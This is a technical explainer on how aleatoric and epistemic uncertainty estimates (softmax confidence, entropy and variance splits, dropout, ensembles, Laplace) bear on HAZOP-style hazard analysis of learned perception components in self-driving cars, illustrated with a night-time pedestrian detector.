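# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in the hazard analysis of learned components

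## What does a hazard analysis ask about a learned component?

In a hazard analysis, engineers search a design for ways it could hurt someone and write requirements that make those ways less likely or less harmful. The standard methods come from industries whose equipment follows known rules. Many newer machines also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Such a component can give a wrong answer even when nothing in it is broken. Sometimes the input does not determine the answer (aleatoric uncertainty), and sometimes the component did not learn the answer in training (epistemic uncertainty). Machine-learning researchers have developed ways to estimate each kind, and safety engineers would like to know whether the estimates can warn them of dangerous errors and help them choose a remedy.

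A car has a forward-facing camera and a neural network that checks every image for pedestrians. When the network detects a person in the car's lane, the car brakes automatically. At night, on a street with no lamps, a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb.

### Hazard, deviation and risk

The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (IEC, 2016) defines a hazard as a source of potential harm. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022) limits the term to potential sources of harm that come from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. On that definition, the hazard in the example is a car that keeps its speed towards a person. The network's failure to report the person is a deviation, a departure of a component's output from what the design intends. A deviation is hazardous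 if it can lead to harm in some situation, but many deviations cannot. For example, no harm follows if the same network overlooks somebody asleep on a bench fifty metres from the road.

ISO defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Car makers usually estimate it with ISO 26262, a standard for faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The standard grades each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (whether the people involved can still avert the harm). *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) shows why the grade must account for the situation. It assesses self-driving vehicles in a depot at two speed ranges. Below 10 mph, a vehicle stops within 10 metres and a collision does little damage. Between 10 and 25 mph, it needs more than 10 metres to stop,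 and an impact at the top of that range can kill. The analysis also separates depots that restrict where people walk from depots that do not.

### How a HAZOP study proceeds

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured team search for deviations from a design's intended behaviour. Chemical engineers developed it for fluids in pipes. A trained leader takes specialists from several disciplines through the design while a recorder writes down what they find. The team divides the system into parts, states what each part should do, and lists the properties that matter, such as flow or pressure. It then applies a fixed list of prompts, called guidewords, to each property. For a cooling pipe that should carry ten litres a minute, "No" means no flow, "Less" means too little flow, and "Reverse" means the coolant runs backwards. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation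 that could happen. IEC describes the result as a matrix of guidewords against properties, with some cells empty because the combination makes no sense.

Engineers have since adapted the method to software, and Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, applied it to the cameras and neural networks of self-driving vehicles. They returned to the classical guidewords because the later software versions assume simple data, such as single numbers, and camera images are more complex. They dropped Before and After, since the order in which a vehicle finds objects matters less than what it finds. They kept Reverse for quantities that can change sign, and added Intermittent because that pattern recurred in reported malfunctions. The table shortens their interpretations and illustrates each with an example from the night-time street.

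| Guideword | Interpretation for perception | On the night-time street |
|---|---|---|
| No or Not | Fails to identify a relevant element | No report of the only person in the lane |
| More | Identifies more elements than are relevant | Reflections on a wet road produce several extra people |
| Less | Identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Two people reported out of a group of five |
| As well as | Identifies an element that is not there | A shadow reported as a person |
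| Part of | Fails to identify an element that is there | The adult reported, the child beside her not |
| Other than / Instead | Assigns the wrong class | The person reported as a litter bin |
| Reverse | Changes the sign of a value | A person walking towards the lane reported as walking away |
| Early | Identifies an object earlier than safety needs | The car brakes for someone still far from the kerb |
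| Late | Identifies an object later than safety needs | First report when the car can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | Element or class changes from image to image | The report comes and goes as the person crosses |

Molloy and McDermid admit that some of these overlap, and suggest that experience may reduce the first five to two: false negatives (something real goes unreported) and false positives (something unreal gets reported).

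They also name the point at which a perception error becomes dangerous. They divide a self-driving system into four stages, Sense, Understand, Decide and Act. The first two build a model of the surroundings, and Decide has to rely on that model because it has nothing else to check it against. A hazardous internal system state arises when the model differs significantly from the real world. Even a flawless planning algorithm will then drive into a person who is missing from the model. Small differences don't count, because every model lags the world by the time that sensing and computing take, and every sensor has finite resolution. For example, a position error of ten centimetres at forty metres is normal.

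Whether a difference is significant depends on the road and on the rest of the design. Molloy and McDermid describe a Tesla whose display showed a cloud formation as a crossing truck. They think this is unlikely to be hazardous because the false truck disappears as the car moves on. Another Tesla classified the moon as an amber traffic light, which could be hazardous because the car may slow for a light that no other driver can see and be hit from behind. Their most serious case is the crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg. They class it as both Late and Intermittent. The software kept changing its classification of her and discarded the record of her past movement each time, so at one point it predicted that she would travel along the left-turn lanes rather than across the road. The changing classification would have mattered far less if the system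 had kept that record.

### One row for the night-time detector

The team records its findings in a table with one row for each deviation. The columns in the adapted method run from the function and parameter to the derived safety requirement, which is a requirement that the analysis itself produces. A row for the example could look like this, turned on its side:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Automatic emergency braking |
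| Parameter | Presence of a pedestrian in the car's lane |
| Guideword | No or Not |
| Deviation | The detector reports no pedestrian although one is in the lane |
| Hazard | The car keeps its speed towards the person |
| Situation | Unlit urban street, night, 50 km/h |
| Causes | (a) Too little light reaches the camera for a dark coat to stand out; (b) the training images contain few people in dark clothes at night; (c) a parked van hides the person; (d) dirt covers the lens |
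| Consequence | Collision, with death or serious injury |
| Derived safety requirements | A sensor that does not depend on visible light also checks the lane; the training set contains a stated share of night-time pedestrians; the car drives more slowly on unlit streets; the camera checks its own lens |

How much the deviation matters depends on the speed in that row. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres each second. If it takes half a second to react to a report and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it stops in about 21 metres. If the component misses the person at 60 metres but detects her at 40, the car can still stop in time. If the first report comes at 15 metres, the car hits her at about 32 km/h.

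Causes (a) and (b) both produce no output, but the second sensor addresses (a), while better training data addresses (b). Molloy and McDermid's worked tables for lane-keeping do not distinguish causes and remedies in this detail. Nearly every row attributes the deviation to "incorrect interpretation of camera data", alongside a malfunctioning camera and environmental factors, and the printed tables omit the derived requirements, though the text discusses a few. Their examples show that the guidewords can describe known failures, but not whether a team using them finds more hazards than a team without them. At the time of writing, Molloy and McDermid had only begun to try the method on a small delivery robot.

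Other work extends the search to the training process. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies guidewords to the dataset, so missing night-time images of pedestrians count as a deviation in their own right. In *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) analyse an underwater vehicle on three levels: the system, the development of the learned component, and the component's inner workings. They found that a team looking only at the system can list "misclassification" as a cause but has few remedies to offer, because many remedies involve how people collect and label the data.

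A HAZOP team looks for departures from the design intent, and IEC warns that the study is only as good as its description of that intent. A more basic difficulty is that nobody writes down what makes a patch of pixels a pedestrian. The developers supply labelled examples and the network fits them, so those examples are the only record of the intent at the level of the image. The team can still state what the car needs ("report every person in the lane in time to stop"), which is why the row above starts from braking.

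### What the detector outputs

A typical detector outputs a box and a set of class probabilities for each candidate region of the image. The box is usually four numbers that fix its position and size. The detector gives no margin of error for these numbers, although an error of a few pixels can shift the estimated distance to a faraway person by metres.

The class probabilities start out as raw scores, one for each class on a fixed list. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

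p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for class k, and the sum runs over all the classes. If the scores are 4.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.3 for background, softmax gives 0.93, 0.05 and 0.02. The largest value, 0.93, is the softmax confidence, which software commonly displays as "93% certain that this is a pedestrian".

That 93% is calculated from the three scores, not from a count of correct detections. Doubling all three scores would leave the ranking the same but raise the confidence to 99.7%. Training pushes the scores towards values that fit the training labels, but whether a confidence of 0.93 corresponds to being right 93 times in 100 has to be measured. An engineer can collect many detections with a confidence near 0.93 and check how many were correct; if about 93% were, the score is calibrated at that level. This result is an average over the test images,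 so if most of them show daylight, the score can pass the test and still be far too high on an unlit street. Molloy and McDermid write that learned models often give a confidence figure without a statistically robust measure behind it and, citing earlier work, that the algorithms are often over-confident on inputs that are rare in the training data. They did not measure calibration themselves.

Two further limits matter for safety. The probabilities must add up to one over the listed classes, so the detector has to divide the probability for a deer in the road among pedestrian, cyclist and background. The detector also reports confidence only for objects it detects, so the most dangerous deviation in the table, a missed person, comes with no score. If every candidate region around the person in the dark coat scores below the threshold, the detector discards them all, and the planning software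 receives neither a box nor a low confidence score.

### Intended conditions, and harm without a fault

Engineers limit what they promise for such a component by stating its operating design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work. ISO allows these conditions to be spatial, temporal, environmental or intrinsic to the system, such as the vehicle's own speed. In the example, the domain might be urban streets up to 50 km/h, day and night, without snow or fog. This domain still includes difficult cases, such as a person in a dark coat on an unlit street. Molloy and McDermid adopt a list of three possible sources of uncertainty in a learned model: the fit of the model, the quality of its input, and use outside the intended scope. The operating design domain addresses the third.

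ISO uses "safety of the intended functionality" to mean the absence of unreasonable risk from harm caused by a system whose specification or performance falls short in some circumstance, even though no part is broken. Its 2022 standard on the subject, ISO 21448, covers these shortfalls and the conditions that trigger them, while ISO 26262 covers faults. ISO 21448 also identifies machine learning as an area where such shortfalls matter.

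### A fixed failure rate and a changing chance of error

After searching for deviations, analysts estimate how likely an accident is. One common tool is the fault tree, which *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes as a diagram of how component failures combine, through AND and OR gates, into a failure of the whole system. Another method estimates how often an error would get past every layer of protection. Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, a talk from the science division of Britain's workplace safety regulator, gives an illustrative example of a self-driving factory vehicle. A navigation error that would lead to a collision occurs once in ten years. Four layers could prevent the collision: software that detects anomalies, a remote operator, a second collision-avoidance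 system based on lidar (laser ranging), and a hard-wired emergency stop. Chambers assumes that they fail on demand with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. Multiplying these probabilities by the error rate gives one collision in a million years, a tenth of the target rate.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Chambers doubts that they do, because the anomaly detector may have learned from the same kind of data as the system it monitors. If the detector fails whenever the main system fails, it adds no protection, and the result drops to exactly the target, with no margin.

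Each of those probabilities is also a single number that the analyst fixes at design time. That suits a relay, whose chance of sticking changes little from day to day. But suppose the pedestrian detector misses one person in 1,000 by day and one in 20 on unlit streets at night, and one encounter in 50 happens on an unlit street at night. The overall rate is about two misses in 1,000. An analyst who enters that figure in the fault tree overstates the daytime miss rate by a factor of two and understates the rate on unlit streets by a factor of 25. Separate rates for day and night help, but the chance of a miss also depends on the pedestrian's coat, the distance, the headlights and obstructions such as a parked van, and no table of rates will list every combination.

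Analysts therefore want a signal, computed for each input, that rises when an error becomes more likely. Some published worksheets already rely on one. For the data link from camera to classifier, Qi and colleagues list the mitigation "maximum safe distance maintained if uncertain", which works only if an onboard system detects the uncertainty. Chambers adds the guideword Overconfidence, with a row in which the factory vehicle relies on its estimate of the free space and attempts a risky manoeuvre, and recommends feeding uncertainty estimates into path planning. Softmax confidence is the first candidate because the detector already computes it. In the example, any candidate would have to rise while the person is still more than 21 metres away, because a later warning can only make the impact less severe.

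## What is the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty?

Softmax confidence is a single number that doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the detector outputs 0.5 for a pedestrian on the unlit street. The uncertainty is aleatoric if too little light reaches the camera, so that an empty road would produce the same pixels just as often and no model could do better than 0.5 from that image. It is epistemic if the training set held too few people in dark coats and a better-trained network would give the right answer from the same pixels.

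Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for a die) is the uncertainty about the output that remains, for a given input and problem definition, even for someone who knows the true relation between inputs and outputs. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) comes from not knowing that relation. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a probability of 50%, as they would for the coin. They could remove the uncertainty about the word, which is epistemic, by checking a dictionary, but the aleatoric uncertainty about the toss would remain.

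In the HAZOP row for the missed pedestrian, the parked van is a source of aleatoric uncertainty, like the weak light. Dirt on the lens can cause both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, because it removes detail from the image and also produces images unlike those in the training set. Aleatoric uncertainty is defined for a given input, and an infrared camera would change that input, so it could resolve some of the uncertainty that remains with the ordinary camera.

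Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic matters to a decision when the agent can postpone it or gather information first. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that Bayesian statisticians often argue that the cause of uncertainty makes no difference to a decision, and they accept this for an agent that must answer at once. A car at 60 metres can slow down for either kind of uncertainty, but the engineers who later ask why it slowed need to know whether more training images would have helped.

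### From reactors and earthquakes to neural networks

Both ideas are nearly as old as probability theory. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) find aleatoric uncertainty in Pascal and Fermat's work on dividing the stakes of an interrupted game, and epistemic uncertainty in Pascal's wager, where God either exists or does not and the gambler does not know which.

Engineers have debated the distinction since the first large risk assessments of American nuclear plants. Earthquake analysts have used it widely since the 1980s, according to *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard*. They treat some parts of their models as randomness and the choice between competing credible models as a gap in knowledge. *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), written for the US nuclear regulator and the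 Department of Energy, separates the two kinds of uncertainty throughout. A panel that reviewed this guidance for the National Academies Press agreed that the separation helps analysts decide where to collect more data, but doubted that it helps the final users, partly because the amount of epistemic uncertainty depends on the type of model the analyst picks.

*Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a practical rule that uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, cited that paper when they applied the distinction to neural networks that interpret images. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point to earlier machine learning work on medical decisions, from 2014, and their own survey later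 set out the concepts for the field as a whole. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, observe that engineers still often mix the two kinds in their calculations, even though the theory is well understood.

### Averaging over networks that fit the data

A network's weights are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine how it turns an image into scores. Here θ is one complete setting of the weights, D is the training data, x is the image and y is the answer. The softmax output of a single network is p(y|x,θ).

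Many settings of the weights fit the same training data about equally well. Bayesian statistics gives each setting a probability, the posterior p(θ|D), which is proportional to how plausible the setting was before training multiplied by how well it accounts for the data. The prediction is the average over all settings, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,θ) p(θ|D) dθ

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with a small sample of settings, such as the ten members of an ensemble. The sampling method greatly affects the result but not the definitions.

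Averaging predictions removes the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The averaged probability of heads is one half for both. To recover the difference, one has to measure how much the individual predictions vary.

The usual measure of uncertainty for a class prediction is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in bits. With two classes it is 0 when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at 50/50. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, split the entropy of the averaged prediction into two terms:

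H[p(y|x,D)] = E_θ[ H[p(y|x,θ)] ] + I(y;θ)

E_θ is the average over the posterior on the weights θ. Once θ is fixed, no doubt about the weights remains, so any entropy left in the prediction must come from the input. The average of these entropies is the aleatoric part. Subtracting it from the entropy of the averaged prediction gives the epistemic part, I(y;θ), which is the mutual information between the answer and the weights. The epistemic part is never negative, because averaging several distributions cannot give a lower entropy than the average of their entropies.

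Mutual information is how much we would expect to learn about the weights from the true label for this one image. If we would learn nothing from the label, more images like this one would not improve the model, which matches the idea of irreducible uncertainty.

### Three cases with ten networks

A simplified detector has two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", and uses an ensemble of ten networks. The table shows how its uncertainty splits into aleatoric and epistemic parts, in bits, for three sets of outputs.

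| Case | Probability of a pedestrian | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 from all ten | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 from five, 0.01 from five | 0.5 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| C | 0.01 from all ten, but a person is there | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The 0.08 is the entropy of a 99/1 split: 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.081.

A and B have the same averaged confidence and total entropy, so an engineer who saw only those figures could not tell them apart. In A, every network's prediction is uncertain because the image is ambiguous, as with the faint trace of a dark coat. In B, each network's prediction is nearly certain, but the two halves of the ensemble predict opposite answers.

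Suppose we then learn that there was a pedestrian. In A, this doesn't change the weight of any network, because all ten gave the event the same probability. In B, Bayes' rule raises the combined weight of the five networks that output 0.99 from one half to 99%, and lowers that of the other five to 1%. The uncertainty about which half to trust falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits. This drop of 0.92 bits is the epistemic term.

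C is the dangerous case because the car drives towards a person while both terms are close to zero, so a threshold on either term or on their total would not catch the error. One such error does not prove that the ensemble is defective, since even a perfectly calibrated detector is wrong on one in every hundred outputs at 0.99. It is a defect if the error happens repeatedly for the same sort of pedestrian. This could happen if the people who labelled the night-time images overlooked pedestrians in dark coats, because all ten networks would then have learned that such patches are road.

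In that situation the epistemic uncertainty is large under its verbal definition, because the ensemble has learned the wrong input-output relation. The estimate is zero because it measures only how much the sampled networks differ. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish two gaps. The first is between the trained network and the best network of its type, and the posterior is meant to represent it. The second is between that best network and the truth, and the standard treatment assumes it is zero. They consider this assumption reasonable for neural networks, which are flexible enough to fit almost any relation, as long as the other assumptions about the data hold. Wrong labels violate those other assumptions, however flexible the network is.

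If one of the ten networks in case C output 0.99 for a pedestrian instead of 0.01, the epistemic term would rise from 0 to 0.41 bits, while the averaged prediction would still assign 89% probability to an empty lane. Whether the epistemic term is useful therefore depends on whether at least one sampled network avoids the mistake the others share.

### The same split for distances

Entropy suits a choice between classes. For a number, such as the distance to the pedestrian, variance is the more common measure. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the law of total variance gives the split:

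Var(y|x,D) = E_θ[ Var(y|x,θ) ] + Var_θ( E[y|x,θ] )

The average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part. If five networks predict that the pedestrian is 38 metres away and five predict 42, each with a standard deviation of 3 metres, the aleatoric part is 9 square metres and the epistemic part is 4. The total of 13 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 metres. Ten networks that all predicted 40 metres with a standard deviation of 3.6 would give about the same total with no epistemic part. Depeweg and colleagues suggest taking square roots to return to the original units, but the parts, here 3 and 2 metres, then no longer add up to the total of 3.6.

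Two simulations tested whether the epistemic term shows what a model has yet to learn. The first drew 750 training points, most of them in three clusters, from a curve whose noise varied along its length. The epistemic term was high in the gaps between the clusters, where more data would help most, but the total uncertainty did not identify those gaps. In the second simulation, of a random two-dimensional system, the epistemic term peaked in a corner where the behaviour was hard to learn, although a different corner had the fewest data, so epistemic uncertainty depends on more than the number of nearby training examples.

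Kendall and Gal made a similar check on photographs, and the results were as expected from the definitions. They trained a network to estimate the depth of each pixel, using a quarter, a half and then all of a set of 400 images. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. They then tested the version trained on all 400 images with indoor photographs from another collection. The epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance hardly changed.

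In their classification results, aleatoric uncertainty increased on unfamiliar inputs, although their summary states that it does not. They trained a network on road scenes to assign a class to every pixel, then tested it on indoor images. The epistemic measure rose almost ninefold, from 0.00136 to 0.0118, and the aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264.

### Ontological uncertainty

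Every formula above sums or averages over possibilities that someone listed beforehand. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, by Gansch and Adee of Bosch, uses a separate term, ontological uncertainty, for complete ignorance of something relevant that the model does not include.

Their example is a universe with two planets. An observer records the planets' positions many times and builds a probability distribution for each. In this model, the uncertainty about a planet's exact position at a given instant is aleatory. The gap between the recorded frequencies and the true probabilities is epistemic, and it shrinks with more observations. Then the planets begin to move in ways that contradict the predictions, because a third planet is pulling on them. The earlier observations had only refined a model that contained two planets.

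The pedestrian detector has the same limitation, since its list of classes has no entry for a deer. An ensemble's mutual information may still rise if its ten networks happen to spread the deer's probability differently over the listed classes. But nothing in their training forces them to differ, and if all ten give "background" 0.99, the result is case C again. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, similarly say that when conditions change in any way between training and use, whether an uncertainty estimate rises depends on the method. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, an article whose prose he says a language model generated, argues that whatever lies outside a model's specification is missing from the error bars entirely, which is too strong a claim for an ensemble.

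Haußmann and colleagues count such changes as epistemic, and many authors use only two categories. Gansch and Adee keep ontological uncertainty as a third category because they think it needs different countermeasures, though they admit that its border with epistemic uncertainty is blurred. Their rule of thumb is that epistemic uncertainty concerns how accurate a model is and ontological uncertainty concerns whether it is correct, with the degree of surprise at a new observation as a guide. By that rule, a missed person in a dark coat is a case of epistemic uncertainty and a deer is a case of ontological uncertainty. Someone pushing a bicycle across the road is harder to place. The detector has separate classes for pedestrians and cyclists, and more training images would help only after the developers had decided which class this person belongs to.

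## How do Bayesian networks and ensembles estimate each kind?

To split uncertainty by entropy or by variance, engineers need networks that realistically estimate the noise in each input, and a sample of networks that differ wherever the training data don't determine the answer. They get the noise estimates by changing what a network outputs and how it trains. Several methods can produce the sample, and they differ greatly in how much computation they need.

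### Training a network to predict its own noise

An ordinary distance network outputs one number, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the measured distance. Kendall and Gal add a second output, a variance σ² for the image in question, and train both outputs with one loss:

L = (y − f)² / (2σ²) + ½ log σ²

Here y is the measured distance and f is the predicted distance. Up to a constant, L is the negative logarithm of the probability density at y under a normal distribution with mean f and variance σ². The idea goes back to a 1994 paper by Nix and Weigend.

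Suppose the predicted distance to a person on the unlit street is 6 metres off. With σ = 1 metre the loss is 18. With σ = 6 metres it falls to 2.3, and with σ = 20 metres it rises again to 3.0, because the logarithm penalises a large variance. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error or, over many similar images, the average squared error. The network learns the noise level from its own errors, so nobody has to label the images with it.

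The same loss gives noisy examples less weight. During training, each example moves the predicted distance towards its label in proportion to (y − f)/σ², so an error of one metre has 36 times less influence on an image with σ = 6 than on one with σ = 1. Wrong labels lose influence in the same way. On Kendall and Gal's 400-image depth set, the new loss reduced the average relative error from 0.167 to 0.149, but the root-mean-square error, which emphasises the largest mistakes, stayed about the same (3.92 and 3.93). The predicted variance was largest for distant points, for reflective surfaces and at edges where one object hides another. Predicting the variance as a second output adds almost no runtime.

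The weakness of this method is that a large error raises σ whatever its cause. If the training set holds few people in dark coats, the errors on them will be large and σ will rise, so the loss will give less weight to the images from which the network most needs to learn. The result looks like aleatoric uncertainty, although more data would remove it. Kendall and Gal found signs of this when they trained one model with only the predicted variance and another with only an epistemic estimate. Both ranked pixels by reliability almost equally well, and they concluded that either estimate partly compensates when the other is absent. σ can also be too small, because a network that memorises its training distances has tiny errors on them, and its predicted variance shrinks accordingly.

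For classification, Kendall and Gal add the noise to the raw scores that go into softmax. The network outputs a score and a variance for each class. The software then draws many noisy copies of the scores, applies softmax to each copy and averages the probabilities. Suppose a two-class network scores "pedestrian" 3 higher than "no pedestrian", which gives a probability of 0.95. If the predicted noise on that difference has a standard deviation of 3, the average drops to about 0.8. This raises the training loss from 0.05 to 0.22 when the label is "pedestrian" and lowers it from 3.0 to 1.6 when the label is "no pedestrian". Predicting a lot of noise therefore lowers the loss on images whose labels are often inconsistent with the scores. Drawing the copies is quick, because the image passes through the network only once.

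For classifiers, a simpler option is to use the entropy of each network's ordinary softmax output as the aleatoric estimate. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by randomly swapping a growing share of the training labels, which should raise only the aleatoric estimate. The epistemic estimate also rose under the approach that puts noise on the scores, but it stayed roughly constant over most of the range under the entropy approach.

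### Sampling networks that fit the data

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at every step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that training with dropout amounts to approximate Bayesian inference in a type of model called a deep Gaussian process. The paper's method, Monte Carlo dropout, keeps dropout on when the network is in use. The same image goes through the network many times with different units missing, and each pass counts as a sample from the posterior on the weights. Kendall and Gal used 50 passes with a fifth of the units off. The variance or entropy formula then splits the uncertainty in the 50 outputs into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

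In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) doubted that dropout gives a true posterior, because a posterior has to depend on the training data and developers often choose the dropout rate without reference to the data. They proposed training several complete networks, five by default, on the same task and averaging their predictions. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the training images in a different order. Every network trains on the full set. An older method gives each one a random resample, but a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and this made the results worse in their experiments. They also tested the common shortcut of training networks to output single numbers and using the spread of those numbers as the uncertainty. On a curve with 20 noisy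 training points, this gave worse estimates than networks that also predicted their own variance.

The Laplace approximation, which dates from the eighteenth century, needs only one trained network. Training searches for the weights at which the loss is lowest. The loss includes a penalty on large weights that acts as the prior, so exp(−loss) is proportional to the posterior. Near the lowest point, the loss for a single weight θ looks like a bowl:

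loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ*) + ½ h (θ − θ*)²

Here θ* is the trained value of the weight and h is the curvature of the loss there. Taking exp(−loss) turns the bowl into a bell curve with mean θ* and variance 1/h. A shallower bowl gives a wider bell curve, because more values of the weight fit the data almost as well as θ*. With many weights, h becomes a matrix called the Hessian, whose inverse gives the variances and covariances.

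The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has 100 trillion entries, which is too many to compute in practice. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) uses a common simplification that applies the Laplace approximation only to the last layer and keeps all earlier weights at their trained values. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) made this version the default in its software, together with a compressed form of the matrix. The scores depend linearly on the last layer's weights, so a Gaussian distribution over the weights gives a Gaussian distribution over the scores. The variance of a score is JᵀΣJ, where Σ is the covariance of the weights and J holds the score's sensitivity to each weight for the given image. This calculation needs no sampling, and a further approximation turns the result into class probabilities.

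| Method | What differs between the sampled networks | Extra training | Extra work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Which units dropout switches off | None, if the network already trains with dropout | Up to 50 times as long for 50 passes, as Kendall and Gal report |
| Deep ensemble | All the weights, because of different starting points and image orders | One full training run per extra member | One full pass per extra member; the passes can run in parallel |
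| Last-layer Laplace | The weights of the last layer | One calculation of curvature after training | Negligible, according to Daxberger and colleagues |

The runtime column matters most in a car. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds per image on a 2017 graphics processor. It had dropout in every layer, so 50 passes would take about 7.5 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 104 metres. Running an ensemble of five such networks one after another would take 0.75 seconds, in which the car travels about 10 metres. Current chips are much faster, but the ratios between these runtimes remain. Networks with dropout only in their last few layers avoid most of the extra runtime, because the earlier layers need to run only once.

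Laplace adds very little computation, and Daxberger and colleagues present it as competitive with methods that need much more. Their results support this for calibration, but Laplace did little to improve how well uncertainty ranked inputs. On five datasets with realistic changes between training and use, such as tissue images from different hospitals, it was much better calibrated than the plain network and about as good as ensembles. To test ranking, they trained classifiers on small photographs and checked whether uncertainty could pick out images from unfamiliar sets. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, with 50% as chance. The plain network reached 92.1%, two Laplace variants 92.2% and 92.4%, and the ensemble 94.0%. Average confidence on the unfamiliar images fell from 76% for the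 plain network to 69% and 56% with Laplace, and to 65% with the ensemble.

A general drop in confidence is of little use for an alarm that goes off above a threshold, since moving the threshold would have the same effect. The alarm's performance depends on how inputs are ranked by uncertainty, and Laplace barely improved on the plain network's ranking. One likely reason is that the last-layer version varies only the last layer. If the earlier layers give a dark coat the same features as bare road, every possible last layer will classify it as road. The members of an ensemble differ in all layers, so one of them may still distinguish the two.

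### Does disagreement measure ignorance?

All of these methods estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much plausible networks differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues admitted that it wasn't obvious when or why an ensemble should give good uncertainty estimates. Young (2026) argues in the preprint *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that disagreement between networks reflects the training procedure rather than the state of knowledge, and proves a theorem for each of two opposite conditions.

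The first theorem is about consistent training, in which every network converges to the single best predictor for the loss. In a street version of Young's example, a faint pattern on unlit roads is a pedestrian 90% of the time in one possible world and 10% in another, and both worlds are equally likely. All the available data come from lit roads and give no information about which world is real. Developers train networks on many simulated worlds of both sorts to predict the label on the unlit road. The best prediction is 0.5, because a network that output 0.9 or 0.1 would be badly wrong half the time. With enough training, every member of the ensemble outputs 0.5.

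The entropy formula then gives one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, as it would for an ambiguous image. But someone who knew which world was real would have only 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, so the true epistemic part is 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their disagreement was 0.33 bits early in training and 0.0005 bits after 3,000 times as much training, while the true value stayed at 0.53. This error could lead an engineer to conclude that the pattern is ambiguous and the car needs another sensor, when a few labelled images from unlit roads would resolve most of the uncertainty.

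The proof requires training to determine the answer for the unlit road too, though only as an average over worlds. Young considers networks that learn from many datasets to make predictions about a new one. A pedestrian detector normally trains once, on a fixed set of images that it can fit almost exactly, which is closer to the conditions of the second theorem.

If a linear model has two inputs and the second is zero in every training example, training adjusts the first weight but leaves the second at its random starting value. For a new image whose second input is 1, the predictions of an ensemble's members therefore differ only because their second weights started at different values. If the developers drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's variance for this image is 0.01. With a standard deviation of 1, the variance is 1, even though the training data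 are the same.

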